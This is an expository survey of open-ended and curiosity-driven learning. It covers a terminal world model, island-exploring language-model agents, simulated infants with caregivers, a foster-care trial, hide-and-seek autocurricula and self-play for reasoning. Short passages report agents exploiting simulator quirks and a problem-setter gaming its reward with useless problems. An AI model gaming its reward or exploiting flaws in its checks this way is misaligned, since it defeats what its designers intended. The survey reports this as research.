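People chose the tasks in all of this work, but in November 2026 the company Induction Labs reported a model that chose its own experience. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), the model explored a terminal using *intrinsic discovery*, a method that produced up to five times more diverse states. The company trained a world model on this experience, with no human-supervised data in that stage. The world model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out benchmark, AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2.

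A terminal world model predicts what the computer will display after a command. If someone has saved a file with three lines and asks the computer to count them, the model should predict "3", so it has to keep track of a file that may not be on the screen. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) instructs such a model to predict the exact next state of the terminal. The paper also describes training agents inside a world model, much as Dreamer 4 was trained inside its model of Minecraft.

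*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) describes AgentWorldBench as a test in which a model receives the history and the latest action and predicts the next observation. Assuming the V2 test works the same way, Induction Labs' model beat Sol at predicting how a computer will respond, which is a different skill from using one to get work done. Sol, which OpenAI introduced as its flagship in July (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), is built to get work done. Buntz (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that it set a record on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of real command-line work.

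The result is still notable because it applies the idea behind curious robots to a language model and a practical environment. But a specialist had a natural advantage over a general model here. Showing that the choice of experience mattered would require a comparison with a model trained on the same amount of experience that it hadn't chosen. "In that stage" is also an important qualification, because it doesn't cover what the model had learned before.

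### Thirty hours on an island

Language models haven't always explored well. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) had them play Little Alchemy 2, a game where players combine elements to discover new ones. Most models did worse than people, but OpenAI's o1 was an exception.

*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models far more freedom. It put thirteen copies of Eko, an agent run by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, on separate copies of a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko observes the island as text and can move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things. The island has no score. Each run lasted thirty hours. Every hour the objects return to their places and the model's context is wiped, but Eko keeps the notes and programs it has written.

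The agents built towers, climbed hills, drew patterns with cubes and bowled with the rock. One discovered that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes, threw it again to confirm this, and concluded that it had an unlimited supply of cubes. Others sometimes did nothing, replying to each automatic prompt to continue with a single full stop. Eight agents recorded climbing the island's tallest point, while another never got onto a raised platform and spent most of its time arranging cubes into shapes such as a butterfly and a sailboat.

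The researchers then set four measurable goals, such as building the tallest possible tower in a fixed time. Agents with thirty hours on the island generally beat newcomers. What they had learned was stored in their notes, since deleting the description of a technique made an agent worse at the goal that needed it, and deleting a false belief improved its performance. This is close to Tolman's latent learning, with written notes in place of the rat's memory. As on URLB, though, the comparison is only with agents that had no earlier experience.

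The thirteen agents also had some direction, because a file in their workspace described Eko as curious, easily bored and keen to explore and learn. The researchers ran five more agents without the file to test how much it affected behaviour. *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments* (Changkun, 2026) describes an informal experiment in which coding agents repeatedly got a clean computer and no goal. Claude always built Conway's Game of Life, a simulation of growing and dying cells, and OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app. An agent without a goal may fall back on whatever its training made most likely. Exploring widely seems to need either encouragement or an environment with something to discover.

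### The debt to experts and to pretraining

Early experience reduces the need for demonstrations but doesn't remove it. In WebShop, early experience with an eighth of the 1,571 human demonstrations beat imitation of the full set, and in ALFWorld half was enough. The agent still needs demonstrations because every alternative it tries branches off from a situation an expert reached, which it might never have reached alone. The expert's choices also show the agent what to aim for, since learning only to predict web pages could teach it what the "Buy Now" button does but not which headphones to buy.

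The researchers used language models to help write the expert demonstrations for four of the eight environments, while ALFWorld and ScienceWorld come with optimal solutions. Comments can also come from language models. *MulFeRL* (2026) ran SDPO for comparison using comments from OpenAI's GPT-4o, so some of what the student learned may have come from a stronger model.

These agents depend more on pretraining. A model can use an error message only if it can already read it and guess the fix, and Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's advantage grew with model size. On the island, Eko's knowledge of bowling, basketball and the constellation Orion plainly came from human text. That knowledge suggested what was worth trying, but Eko had to find out for itself how the rock behaved.

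*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Levine, 2026) describes two models that start from random connections and train without human data. One writes short programs that produce sequences of bytes, and the other learns to predict the sequences. The first earns reward for sequences at the edge of what the second can predict, much as XLand selected games at the edge of its agents' ability. Although neither model trains on natural data, the predictor gets steadily better at predicting several kinds of it as computing power increases. This shows that a model can learn something general from experience that no person supplied, though so far the gain is in predicting data, not acting on the world.

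## A simulated infant with a caregiver and no external reward

Human infants are the only learners known to reach human-level intelligence, and they do it in the company of people who feed them, talk to them and show them toys. Few AI agents have had such company. Mondol, Pothula and Park (2020) write in *Modeling Social Interaction for Baby in Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics* that general agents will need more than existing datasets or "only reward-based environments", which leave out what an infant experiences early in life. To supply this experience, they propose SEDRo (Simulated Environment for Developmental Robotics), a virtual home with a baby for the AI to control and a mother to look after it.

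### Learning about cola

*SEDRo* (Pothula, Mondol and colleagues, 2020) argues that reward is a good way to teach one skill but a poor way to teach many. It notes that robots trained with reward quickly learn to follow spoken directions, but that nobody knows how to extend this ability to cooking. Infants learn more slowly but become more flexible. It takes them a long time to start following instructions, and parents can't toilet-train an eight-month-old with treats, but at around two, children acquire language and can use it to do many things.

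Deokgun Park, who leads the SEDRo project, offers an explanation in *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Park conjectures that an agent taught language with explicit reward *overfits*, meaning that what it learns works only for the task it trained on. Suppose an agent earns reward for going to whatever object it hears named. After practising with a small red box and a large blue key, it may well be able to find a small blue box. But it has learned how much reward each movement will bring, which doesn't help it answer a question or make soup.

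Park thinks the main purpose of language is to let people learn from other people's experiences. A rabbit that had to learn about wolves by trial and error would not survive its first encounter with one. Park gives the example of someone who has never seen cola and takes a chance on drinking a dark, fizzy liquid. It tastes good, so next time they drink it on purpose. If a friend had told them that cola is a dark, fizzy drink and tastes good, their behaviour should have changed in the same way.

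In symbols, let π be the agent's policy, e an experience and d a description of it. The agent understands d if

U(π, e) = U(π, d)

where U is the policy after learning. If drinking cola raises the chance of choosing it again from 50% to 90%, hearing about it should also raise the chance to 90%. Park defines human-level AI as an agent for which every possible experience has such a description. This is a demanding standard, since few people who read about childbirth or a parachute jump would react exactly as if they had been through it.

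Ordinary reward training can teach an agent half of the sentence about cola. A designer can reward the agent for pointing at the dark, fizzy drink when it hears those words. But that reward is for pointing correctly, whereas "it tasted good" refers to a reward that comes from drinking. Park argues that for "it tasted good" to refer to anything, the agent needs a separate reward system of its own.

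The weak transfer that Xi and colleagues found between environments fits Park's conjecture, though their agents had learned language before any reward. Language models fit it less well. They learn to use words mainly by predicting text, which is consistent with Park's doubts about reward, but they have no body or mother. A model told that a ball is hot will usually advise against touching it. So even if reward is a poor way to teach language, infancy may not be the only good way.

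### SEDRo's baby and mother

Pothula and colleagues compare a newborn's problem to sitting at a control panel with a million lights and a million buttons, none of them labelled. Some buttons seem to change the pattern of lights and others don't. SEDRo makes this easier by starting with only a few of the lights and buttons and adding more as the baby grows:

| Stage | Age | Body and senses |
|---|---|---|
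| Fetus | before birth | touch and movement, no sight |
| Immobile | under 3 months | near-sighted, too weak to crawl |
| Crawling | 4 to 10 months | full vision, sits, handles objects, babbles |
| Walking | from 11 months | strong enough to walk, first words |

The baby has 2,110 touch sensors, about half of them on its head. Each eye has a sharp central view 8 degrees wide and a blurrier one 100 degrees wide, so the baby has to aim its eyes to see anything well. It also senses the positions of its joints and how much food is in its stomach.

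When the stomach level falls too low, the baby needs to cry, and the mother comes and feeds it. She also holds up toys, looks at them and names them. Her speech reaches the baby one letter per time step, so the word "ball" takes four steps. Each letter is a list of 26 numbers, with one set to 1 and the rest to 0. This encoding loses the exaggerated tone that parents use with babies, which Mondol and colleagues regard as important for learning language. They plan to add real sound.

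The mother follows a script, built from scenes that the researchers choose from the psychology literature and actors perform for motion capture. The mother can speak on a schedule or respond to something the baby does, such as cooing or touching a toy, but she can't hold a conversation, so Pothula and colleagues stop at twelve months. Talk between a mother and a young baby goes mostly one way, so a script is just about adequate, but it can't take the baby beyond its first few words.

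They decided against using online videos instead, partly because infants can learn a language from a live tutor but not from a recording of the same lesson. This is good evidence that company matters for infants' learning, but weaker evidence that it matters for machines', since VPT learned a great deal about Minecraft from recordings.

SEDRo gives no reward, so the agent has to generate its own, for example a positive one when food arrives and a negative one when its stomach is empty. In practice, researchers write this reward system by hand, and the result is close to the energy reward in Avalon. Moving the reward from the environment's code to the agent's code changes little about what the agent learns from. SEDRo differs from Avalon mainly in having the mother and needing an agent that can learn from her when no food is involved.

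In Park's design for such an agent, modules learn to predict what they will receive next. Reward briefly speeds up their learning, so they remember events around a meal better than those of an uneventful afternoon. Park would also build in instincts, such as attending to faces, following another person's gaze and finding a kind tone of voice rewarding. When Park tested the predictive part on half a million characters of text, it learned, but ordinary language models did better.

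### The language acquisition test

A child who grows up without other people doesn't learn to talk, and neither does a puppy raised by a human family. Park concludes that language requires both the right environment and the right learner, and proposes to test the learner by raising it in the right environment. An agent that starts with no language grows up in SEDRo, and the researchers then tell it that the red ball is hot. The agent passes if it treats the ball as it would after touching it and getting hurt.

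Park argues by induction that an agent that can learn one description this way could go on to learn a description of anything. The argument doesn't work, because learning one kind of description doesn't guarantee that an agent can learn the others. A dog might learn to avoid whatever its owner calls hot, but it still wouldn't understand a description of a bad mortgage. The test is better as a first milestone than as proof of human-level ability.

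SEDRo borrows experiments from developmental psychology to test agents that can't yet understand words. In one, a baby watches a rod move behind a box that hides its middle. Babies older than about four months take it for a single rod and are surprised to see two separate pieces. Researchers can run the same scene in SEDRo and measure where the agent looks.

Park's 2021 paper sets out six experiments, starting with eye movements and ending with the language test. None of the papers on SEDRo reports an agent that passed. Park also accepts that a failure would be hard to interpret, because either the environment or the agent could be at fault. Defenders of the reward-is-enough hypothesis can likewise blame the environment or the agent's design when an agent doesn't become intelligent, so neither side has a test that the other would have to accept.

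### A caregiver who responds to pointing

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) tried a much smaller version of the idea and trained agents in it. A virtual infant with two jointed arms shares a closed room with a caregiver, a pink ball and a green ball. The infant can turn, move around and swing its arms. Each episode lasts 200 seconds, and nothing in the room gives reward.

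The caregiver watches the infant until it points at something, which it does by facing an object with one arm straight out for five time steps. What happens next depends on the object:

- If the infant points at the caregiver, they play hide-and-seek. The caregiver moves behind the infant, waits for the infant to find it, and then moves again.
- If it points at the pink ball, the caregiver fetches the ball and rolls it to the infant.
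- If it points at the green ball, the caregiver throws that ball around the room, fetches it and throws it again.

If the infant never points, the caregiver just keeps watching. Nobody tells the infant that pointing does anything.

Doyle and colleagues compared six kinds of agent, with three training runs of 20 million steps for each. One acted at random. Three earned the intrinsic rewards for prediction error, disagreement and random network distillation (RND) that Laskin and colleagues tested on URLB. The last two earned reward for *learning progress*, the amount by which the agent's world model had improved on an older version of itself. They differed in how they kept the older version. These are the percentages of episodes in which each game began:

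| Agent | Hide-and-seek | Rolling | Throwing | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Prediction error | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Disagreement | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| RND | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Learning progress (δ) | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Learning progress (γ) | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

The agent that acted at random started a game in 39% of episodes, so pointing by accident is easy. But the agents using disagreement and RND started games in more than twice as many episodes, and their play was much more varied. The agent rewarded for prediction error ran into a version of the noisy-television problem. It got the caregiver to roll it the ball and then batted the ball between its arms, because its world model never learned to predict the bounces.

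Rewarding learning progress should avoid this trap, and Li's agents did well with a reward of that kind. But in this simple room, one version was no better than chance and the other was much worse. Evidently, an agent that seeks progress won't necessarily find the parts of the world where it could make the most progress.

The researchers then tested each agent's world model on experiences that other agents had collected. The disagreement and RND agents' models predicted these experiences better than the models of the random, prediction-error and γ-progress agents did. But the δ-progress agent's model also predicted well, although that agent played far less, so frequent play can't be the only way to get a good world model.

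Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise from curiosity, without a task reward or any special reward for being social. This fits the infant's behavior, but the word "social" may suggest too much. The infant has learned that holding out an arm makes interesting things happen. A machine that launched balls when pointed at might have held the infant's attention equally well, but the study didn't compare the caregiver with one.

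### An attentive caregiver and an inattentive one

The second experiment varied how often the caregiver responded. At the start of each episode, the simulation randomly determined whether the caregiver would react to pointing at all. The probability that it would was fixed throughout training at 1%, 5%, 20%, 80%, 95% or 99%. All the infants earned the disagreement reward and trained for 10 million steps. Doyle and colleagues then tested every world model on two collections of scenes, one from infants whose caregivers nearly always responded and one from infants whose caregivers hardly ever did.

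In the first collection, balls rolled and bounced and the caregiver ran after them. Infants with more responsive caregivers predicted these scenes much better. In the quieter second collection, the same infants predicted the balls and the caregiver slightly worse than infants with inattentive caregivers. The difference was probably small because a ball nobody throws stays where it is, which isn't hard to predict even for an infant used to flying balls.

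By contrast, the gains and losses in predicting the infant's own body were balanced. Infants with inattentive caregivers spent more time exploring their own movements, and got better at predicting those movements by about as much as the other infants got worse.

This is unusually direct evidence for the missing-experience objection, because the reward formula, the body and the room stayed the same and only the caregiver's behaviour changed. But the experiment measured only prediction. A good world model helped agents learn tasks later on URLB, and the same may be true here, but none of these infants had a task to learn. The infants with attentive caregivers also had an advantage on the busy scenes, because those scenes closely resembled their training.

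### Simulated infants since 2025

Newer projects have developed separate parts of what SEDRo was meant to combine. In *Baby Sophia*, Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated infant to touch its own body and watch its hands, as babies do in their first months. The infant has no caregiver or language. Its body has 17,175 touch sensors, which the researchers grouped into regions so that the infant could learn about an elbow instead of several hundred separate points.

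The infant earned 5 points the first time it ever touched a body part and 1 point for the first touch of that part in each episode. Further touches earned less and less, and after the tenth it lost points, as if it had become bored. The infant learned to reach 32 of its 34 body parts when it started in a fixed pose and switched to random starting poses halfway through training. It reached 26 when it always started in the same pose and 24 when it always started in a random one.

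The infant was less successful at watching its hands. It kept its left hand in view of both eyes over 98% of the time and almost never looked at its right. The reward helps explain this. The infant earned 0.5 points per step for seeing one hand with both eyes and 2 for seeing both hands with both eyes. To get the higher reward, it had to move its second arm into view without losing sight of the first hand, and its random variations in movement were too small to do this.

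The hand-watching reward is hard to accept as pure curiosity with no external supervision, which is how Zarifis and colleagues describe these signals, because it is given for exactly the behavior the researchers wanted to see. It is closer to a task reward than to the rewards in Doyle and colleagues' room, where the infant received no reward for pointing.

Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, come closer to Park's interest in language. Their simulated robot, which looks like a small truck crane, hears commands such as "touch the top yellow pillar". Six verbs, six colours and five shapes make 180 possible commands. The robot practised 60 of them and then had to carry out the other 120. It learned to choose movements that increase

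I + r + H

where I is how much an observation changes the robot's internal estimate of its situation, r is the reward for carrying out the command and H is the randomness of its movements. The first term is the robot's curiosity. Its world model meanwhile learns to make I smaller, so the robot has to keep looking for something new.

After 60,000 trials, the curious robots carried out 85.1% of the commands they had never practised, while robots without the curiosity term carried out 41%. With twice as much training, the robots without curiosity reached 80.8%, so curiosity made learning about twice as fast but wasn't essential to the result.

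The number of words mattered more. When there were only 48 possible commands and the robot had practised a third of them, its success on new ones fell to 29%. Hearing "red" with many shapes and verbs gives a robot more evidence that it is a separate word than hearing it in a handful of phrases.

These robots did earn reward for obeying, so they are relevant to Park's conjecture. They generalised well to new combinations of words, which Park already accepted was possible, but nobody tested them on a different use of language. They also had help that an ordinary reward doesn't provide. Whenever a robot achieved any of the possible goals, even the wrong one, a second voice named what it had just done, much as a parent might say "you pushed the ball". Tinker and colleagues acknowledge that their robot otherwise lacks the social support infants get, and that communication runs only from the tutor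 to the robot.

In *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*, Chen and Chen (2026) describe experiments in which a simulated robot called Reachy learned words from a caregiver who met its needs, such as hunger and thirst. Through reinforcement learning, it came to associate made-up words with those needs and with the objects that satisfy them. How reliably and promptly the caregiver responded affected what it learned. This resembles SEDRo's crying baby, with reward that comes from the robot's own needs, but learning to ask for a drink is much easier than learning from a description of one.

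The most realistic simulated caregiver so far is in *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver* (Vaculinova and Hoffmann, 2026), which adds an adult woman to MIMo, the simulated infant that Baby Sophia also uses. Vaculinova and Hoffmann recorded an actor holding, swaying and stroking a newborn-sized doll in eight short scenes, and transferred her movements to the caregiver. The simulator records what the infant sees, every touch on its skin, and whether each touch came from the caregiver, the infant itself or something else in the room.

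To check the simulated touches, Vaculinova and Hoffmann covered the actor's upper body in skin-safe paint, had her hold the doll and photographed where the paint came off. The simulator reproduced most of the contacts but missed many on the head, which it treats as a simple sphere. The simulated infant doesn't learn yet and, like the doll, moves only when the caregiver moves it. Vaculinova and Hoffmann hope that the infant and caregiver will eventually both act and respond to each other, which SEDRo's scripted mother also can't do.

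### Children moved from institutions to foster care

Researchers can't raise children without caregivers to see what happens, but governments have sometimes come close to doing so. At the end of the twentieth century, Romania kept tens of thousands of children in institutions. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project studied 136 of these children, who were on average 22 months old at the start. It randomly assigned half to foster families, which the researchers recruited and paid for, and half to the usual care. Without random assignment, comparing children in institutions with those who had left for families would have been misleading, because families may have chosen the healthier ones.

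Humphreys, King and colleagues (2022), in *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, tested them again at 18, along with a comparison group who had never lived in an institution. These are the average scores, on scales where the average for the general population is 100:

| | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall IQ | 64.7 | 73.5 | 94.8 |
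| Verbal comprehension | 65.9 | 76.4 | 95.0 |
| Processing speed | 71.9 | 79.2 | 95.7 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 71.3 | 76.8 | 96.0 |
| Working memory | 74.4 | 81.8 | 97.0 |

Foster care raised IQ by about 9 points, and the difference remained nearly 14 years after the project handed its foster homes to the local authorities. Earlier tests had found gains of 5 to 9 points. The largest gain was in verbal comprehension, as one might expect if the children had been talked to too little. The differences in perceptual reasoning and working memory could be due to chance. The real effect of a family may be larger, because many children assigned to usual care later moved to families too, and the analysis still counts them in their original group.

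Institutions deprived children of much more than company, so this result doesn't prove that intelligence needs a caregiver. Typically a few staff looked after many children, who all ate, slept and used the toilet at set times. The children had little to look at or play with and heard little speech. A foster home changed all of this at once, and Humphreys and colleagues say they can't rule out better food, schools or neighbourhoods as part of the explanation.

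The observed quality of care in early childhood accounted statistically for 49% of the gain in IQ, and how securely the child was attached to a caregiver accounted for 71%. These shares overlap, so they can't be added together. Height, weight and head size accounted for no significant part of the gain, which counts somewhat against food as the main cause. But these figures are weaker evidence than the 9-point gain, because the study assigned children to homes at random, but not to warm or cold foster parents, and a brighter or healthier child may be easier to bond with.

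The larger gap, about 26 points between the children who had lived in institutions and those who never had, is even harder to interpret. Nobody randomly assigned children to the never-institutionalized group, so the two groups may have differed before birth.

The trial is a problem for Silver and colleagues' suggestion that intelligence depends little on the specifics of a person's experience, because a change of home at the age of two made a difference that was still measurable at 18. But most of the young adults who had stayed in usual care could take a test of vocabulary and reasoning, which is far beyond any of the simulated infants. The young adults had acquired language and general abilities in a very poor environment, with the help of a human brain and at least some human company.

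No ethical trial could deprive an infant of company while keeping everything else the same, but researchers could easily do this in a simulator. They could remove the mother from SEDRo, have a machine deliver the milk on the same schedule, and see what the simulated infant fails to learn.

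## Hide-and-seek and other contests between learning agents

SEDRo's mother follows a script, so an infant could eventually learn everything she can teach. But a rival that is also learning can change its behaviour whenever it starts to lose. *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) proposes that agents that have to adapt to one another can keep creating new problems for one another without a designer.

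### The problem problem

An agent can only become as clever as its environments require, so designers have to keep building new ones, which is slow. Leibo and colleagues call this the *problem problem*.

They illustrate this with a solitaire version of Go. A player puts black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board, and after finding it the player has nothing left to learn. If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the best place for a black stone depends on what White will do, and this two-player game has occupied millions of people for thousands of years.

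Leibo and colleagues call a series of problems that arises this way an *autocurriculum*. It gives agents a reason to explore without any bonus for curiosity. An agent does whatever has earned the most reward so far, until a rival learns to counter it and the agent has to try something else. Cooperation can have a similar effect. Herders who share a pasture may need a rule against overgrazing, and then have to decide who will enforce it.

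The reward in a contest is still a single number, assigned by a fixed rule such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the behaviour that earns it changes with the opponent. Silver and colleagues count other agents as part of the environment, so they could cite a successful contest as evidence for their view of reward. The same result would also support the missing-experience objection, because an agent would learn much less from that reward without a rival.

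Reward no longer measures progress when an agent plays a copy of itself in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the two rewards add up to zero however good the agent becomes. Researchers have to look at the agent's behaviour instead, or test it on something else.

### Six strategies in hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game of hide-and-seek between learning agents in a simulated world with realistic physics. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among random walls, three to nine boxes and two ramps. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

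A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 steps, the seekers can't move and nobody earns reward. After that, each hider earns 1 point per step if no seeker can see any hider, and loses 1 otherwise. Each seeker gets the opposite reward. Agents also lose 10 points for straying too far from the play area, but they earn nothing for touching a box or a ramp.

| Team | New strategy | Games played so far |
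|---|---|---|
| Both | Hiders run away and seekers chase them | few |
| Hiders | Build a fort from boxes and walls, and lock it | 25 million |
| Seekers | Push a ramp up to the fort and jump in | 100 million |
| Hiders | Lock the ramps at the edge of the area before building | 110 million |
| Seekers | "Surf" to the fort on top of a box | 380 million |
| Hiders | Lock every box before building | more than 380 million |

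Baker and colleagues had expected locking the ramps to be the last step. But the simulator lets agents propel themselves even when they aren't touching the ground, so a seeker could drag a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box, grab it and ride it to the fort. This surfing took about 91 billion steps of play to appear. The last two strategies therefore arose from a quirk of the simulator. Some hiders also found a way to leave the play area while shielding themselves with boxes.

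In a variant where hiders had to protect food, the researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. The rules allowed this, and it is a better example of invention than surfing.

The agents needed a good deal of support from the contest's designers to develop all six strategies. Without walls, only four appeared, and only two appeared when each team also had just one agent. During training, the agents' critic network received information about the whole world, including what the agents couldn't see. When Baker and colleagues removed this extra information, agents trained with the same computing power never progressed beyond using ramps.

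The researchers also trained agents on curiosity in the same world, rewarding them for reaching rarely visited states. These agents moved boxes a lot when the reward counted only the boxes' positions, but much less when it also counted details such as rotation and speed. Competition directed the agents towards useful objects without anyone choosing which details mattered, although people had chosen to fill the world with boxes, ramps and locks.

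### Five tests of transfer

Baker and colleagues then gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with the same controls and kinds of object. They compared them with agents that had first trained on curiosity and agents that started from scratch:

| Task | Result for hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Find and lock a box, then return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover | Slightly better than both |
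| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight to the left or right | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

The shelter result is the most damaging, because the hiders had already built shelters over hundreds of millions of games. Baker and colleagues think the agents' skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek for the agents to reuse them in further training, and that the successes came from reusing representations of the world.

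In another test that supports this, the researchers saved agents at each of the six stages and trained them on the same tasks. On the first task in the table, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first, so some kind of memory or navigation had improved. But on the two building tasks, agents that had never used a tool did about as well as those that had been through every stage. The contest produced an impressive series of strategies, but they hardly transferred, even to other tasks in the same simulator. XLand's agents, which also faced other players but in hundreds of thousands of different games, gained much more from their earlier training.

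### SPIRAL: language models that play themselves

Language models might transfer more of what they learn, because they can use the same words to reason about a card game and an equation. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models play three text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker (a tiny version of poker) and a negotiation over wood and gold. The model writes out its reasoning before each move and receives a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. This training includes no mathematics problems.

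One network plays both sides, and some games favour one side. SPIRAL therefore keeps a running average reward, b, for each game and role, and uses the advantage

A = R − b

where R is the final reward. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe wins 60% of games, draws 20% and loses 20%, for an average of 0.4. A win from that side has an advantage of 0.6, while a win from the weaker side has an advantage of 1.4. Without this correction, models gradually stopped reasoning and just wrote moves such as "bet".

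These are average scores on eight benchmarks, six of mathematics and two of general knowledge and science. The imitation column is for models that learned from 25,000 games played by a larger model:

| Model | Before | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
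| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues also tried opponents that didn't learn. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the model they were training went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than with self-play. They conclude that it had learned to exploit a fixed opponent. The rising win rate could also mean that it was getting better at the games, but the smaller gain in reasoning is evidence that an opponent that improves along with the model is more useful.

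It is less clear that self-play worked by supplying new problems. Training on Kuhn Poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4 and gave it about nine-tenths of the gain from all three games. Kuhn Poker has three cards, six possible deals and five ways the betting can go, so a round can play out in only 30 ways, too few to keep producing new challenges. More likely, playing it strengthened habits the model already had from pretraining, such as working through cases one at a time. That would also explain why Llama and the DeepSeek model, which had already received further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

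### Smaller gains in later experiments

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's official code. In their results, the average gain over the same eight benchmarks was 4.4 points instead of 10.5, and half of it came from one benchmark, Minerva Math. On two competition sets, the AIME 2024 score didn't change and the AMC 2023 score fell from 50% to 45%, a difference of two problems.

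Feng and colleagues argue that rewarding a model for winning reinforces "King beats Queen" as much as calculating an expected value, though only the second is useful in mathematics. Their method uses GPT-4 to rate how abstract and how progressive the reasoning is, and adjusts the advantage accordingly. This raised the average to 43.3, well above their rerun of SPIRAL but below the 44.5 that Liu and colleagues originally reported. Differences in set-up evidently matter about as much as the method. The ratings also add a stronger model's judgement to the reward, so the trained model no longer learns from the game alone.

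*MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested SPIRAL on Qwen3-4B, which already had reasoning training. The model's average score on seven benchmarks rose by 3 points, but two of them accounted for the whole gain, and its score on difficult science questions fell. The paper's own agents, which also played a cooperative card game, helped most when several copies worked together on a question, which is closer to what they had learned from the games.

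The most useful controls are in Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GameSmith*. They first trained four models on a larger model's written reasoning, either from playing SPIRAL's games or from solving ordinary reasoning problems, with the same amount of text. They then added self-play to the models that had learned from games. These are averages over 13 benchmarks:

| Model | Before | Ordinary problems | SPIRAL's games | Games, then self-play |
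|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 63.8 |

Games were about as good a source of reasoning as ordinary problems for three of the models, but useless for Mistral. Self-play then added between 0.2 and 1.9 points. It may help an untrained model more, since these models had already made the easy gains by learning from the larger model's reasoning. But the result suggests that self-play adds only modestly to what a model learns from a good teacher.

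*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports more transfer when models learn from a richer signal, a search through possible moves that ranks the alternatives and shows their consequences. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate in unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, though the benefit again depended on the model.

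### When a contest stops teaching

Competing agents can cycle through the same strategies. If one agent always plays rock, its rival learns to play paper, the first agent switches to scissors, and soon both are back where they began. The usual remedy is to train each agent against many past versions of its rival as well as the latest one. Against an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, every move wins, draws and loses equally often, so always playing the same move gives no advantage.

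A similar difficulty arises when one copy of a language model sets problems and another solves them. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes training in which the problems look varied within each round but recur in later rounds or test the same skill in different words. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) reports that one such method, R-Zero, made a model worse at AMC problems. In the same comparison, training on a spy-detection game that penalises gaps in a player's reasoning raised scores on all three of the harder benchmarks.

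The problem-setter can also find exploits, much as the seekers did. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that over long runs the problem-setter earns reward with needlessly complicated problems that teach the solver nothing. They added a guide, a third role that scores each problem for clarity and for relevance to problems the solver can't yet do. After 200 rounds, a model with 7 billion parameters proved more theorems than a model with 671 billion parameters given four attempts at each theorem.

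Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Survive or Collapse* that designers have paid too much attention to the reward. A strict filter on which problems entered training kept self-play stable with every reward they tried, even one that only checked whether the solver's answers agreed with each other. None of these rewards kept self-play stable without the filter.

Other contests stop producing new strategies. In a game with few strategies, both players can settle on moves that neither can improve on. Baker and colleagues doubt that hide-and-seek would produce a seventh strategy without changes to the world. Li and colleagues had a language model write new games and checked each one against a second, independently written version. With the amount of text held fixed, learning from 23 families of games averaged 63.5, compared with 59.1 for four families. Adding more play from a fixed set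 of 29 families stopped helping after about 1,000 examples.

Leibo and colleagues think people avoid cycling through the same strategies because human cultures preserve inventions for so long. Others copy an invention, so it outlives its inventor and the next generation can build on it. Baker and colleagues' agents had no such way to preserve what they learned. They were excellent at keeping count of hidden boxes in the first stage of hide-and-seek but had lost the ability by the later stages.

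## Learning from skilled agents in the same world

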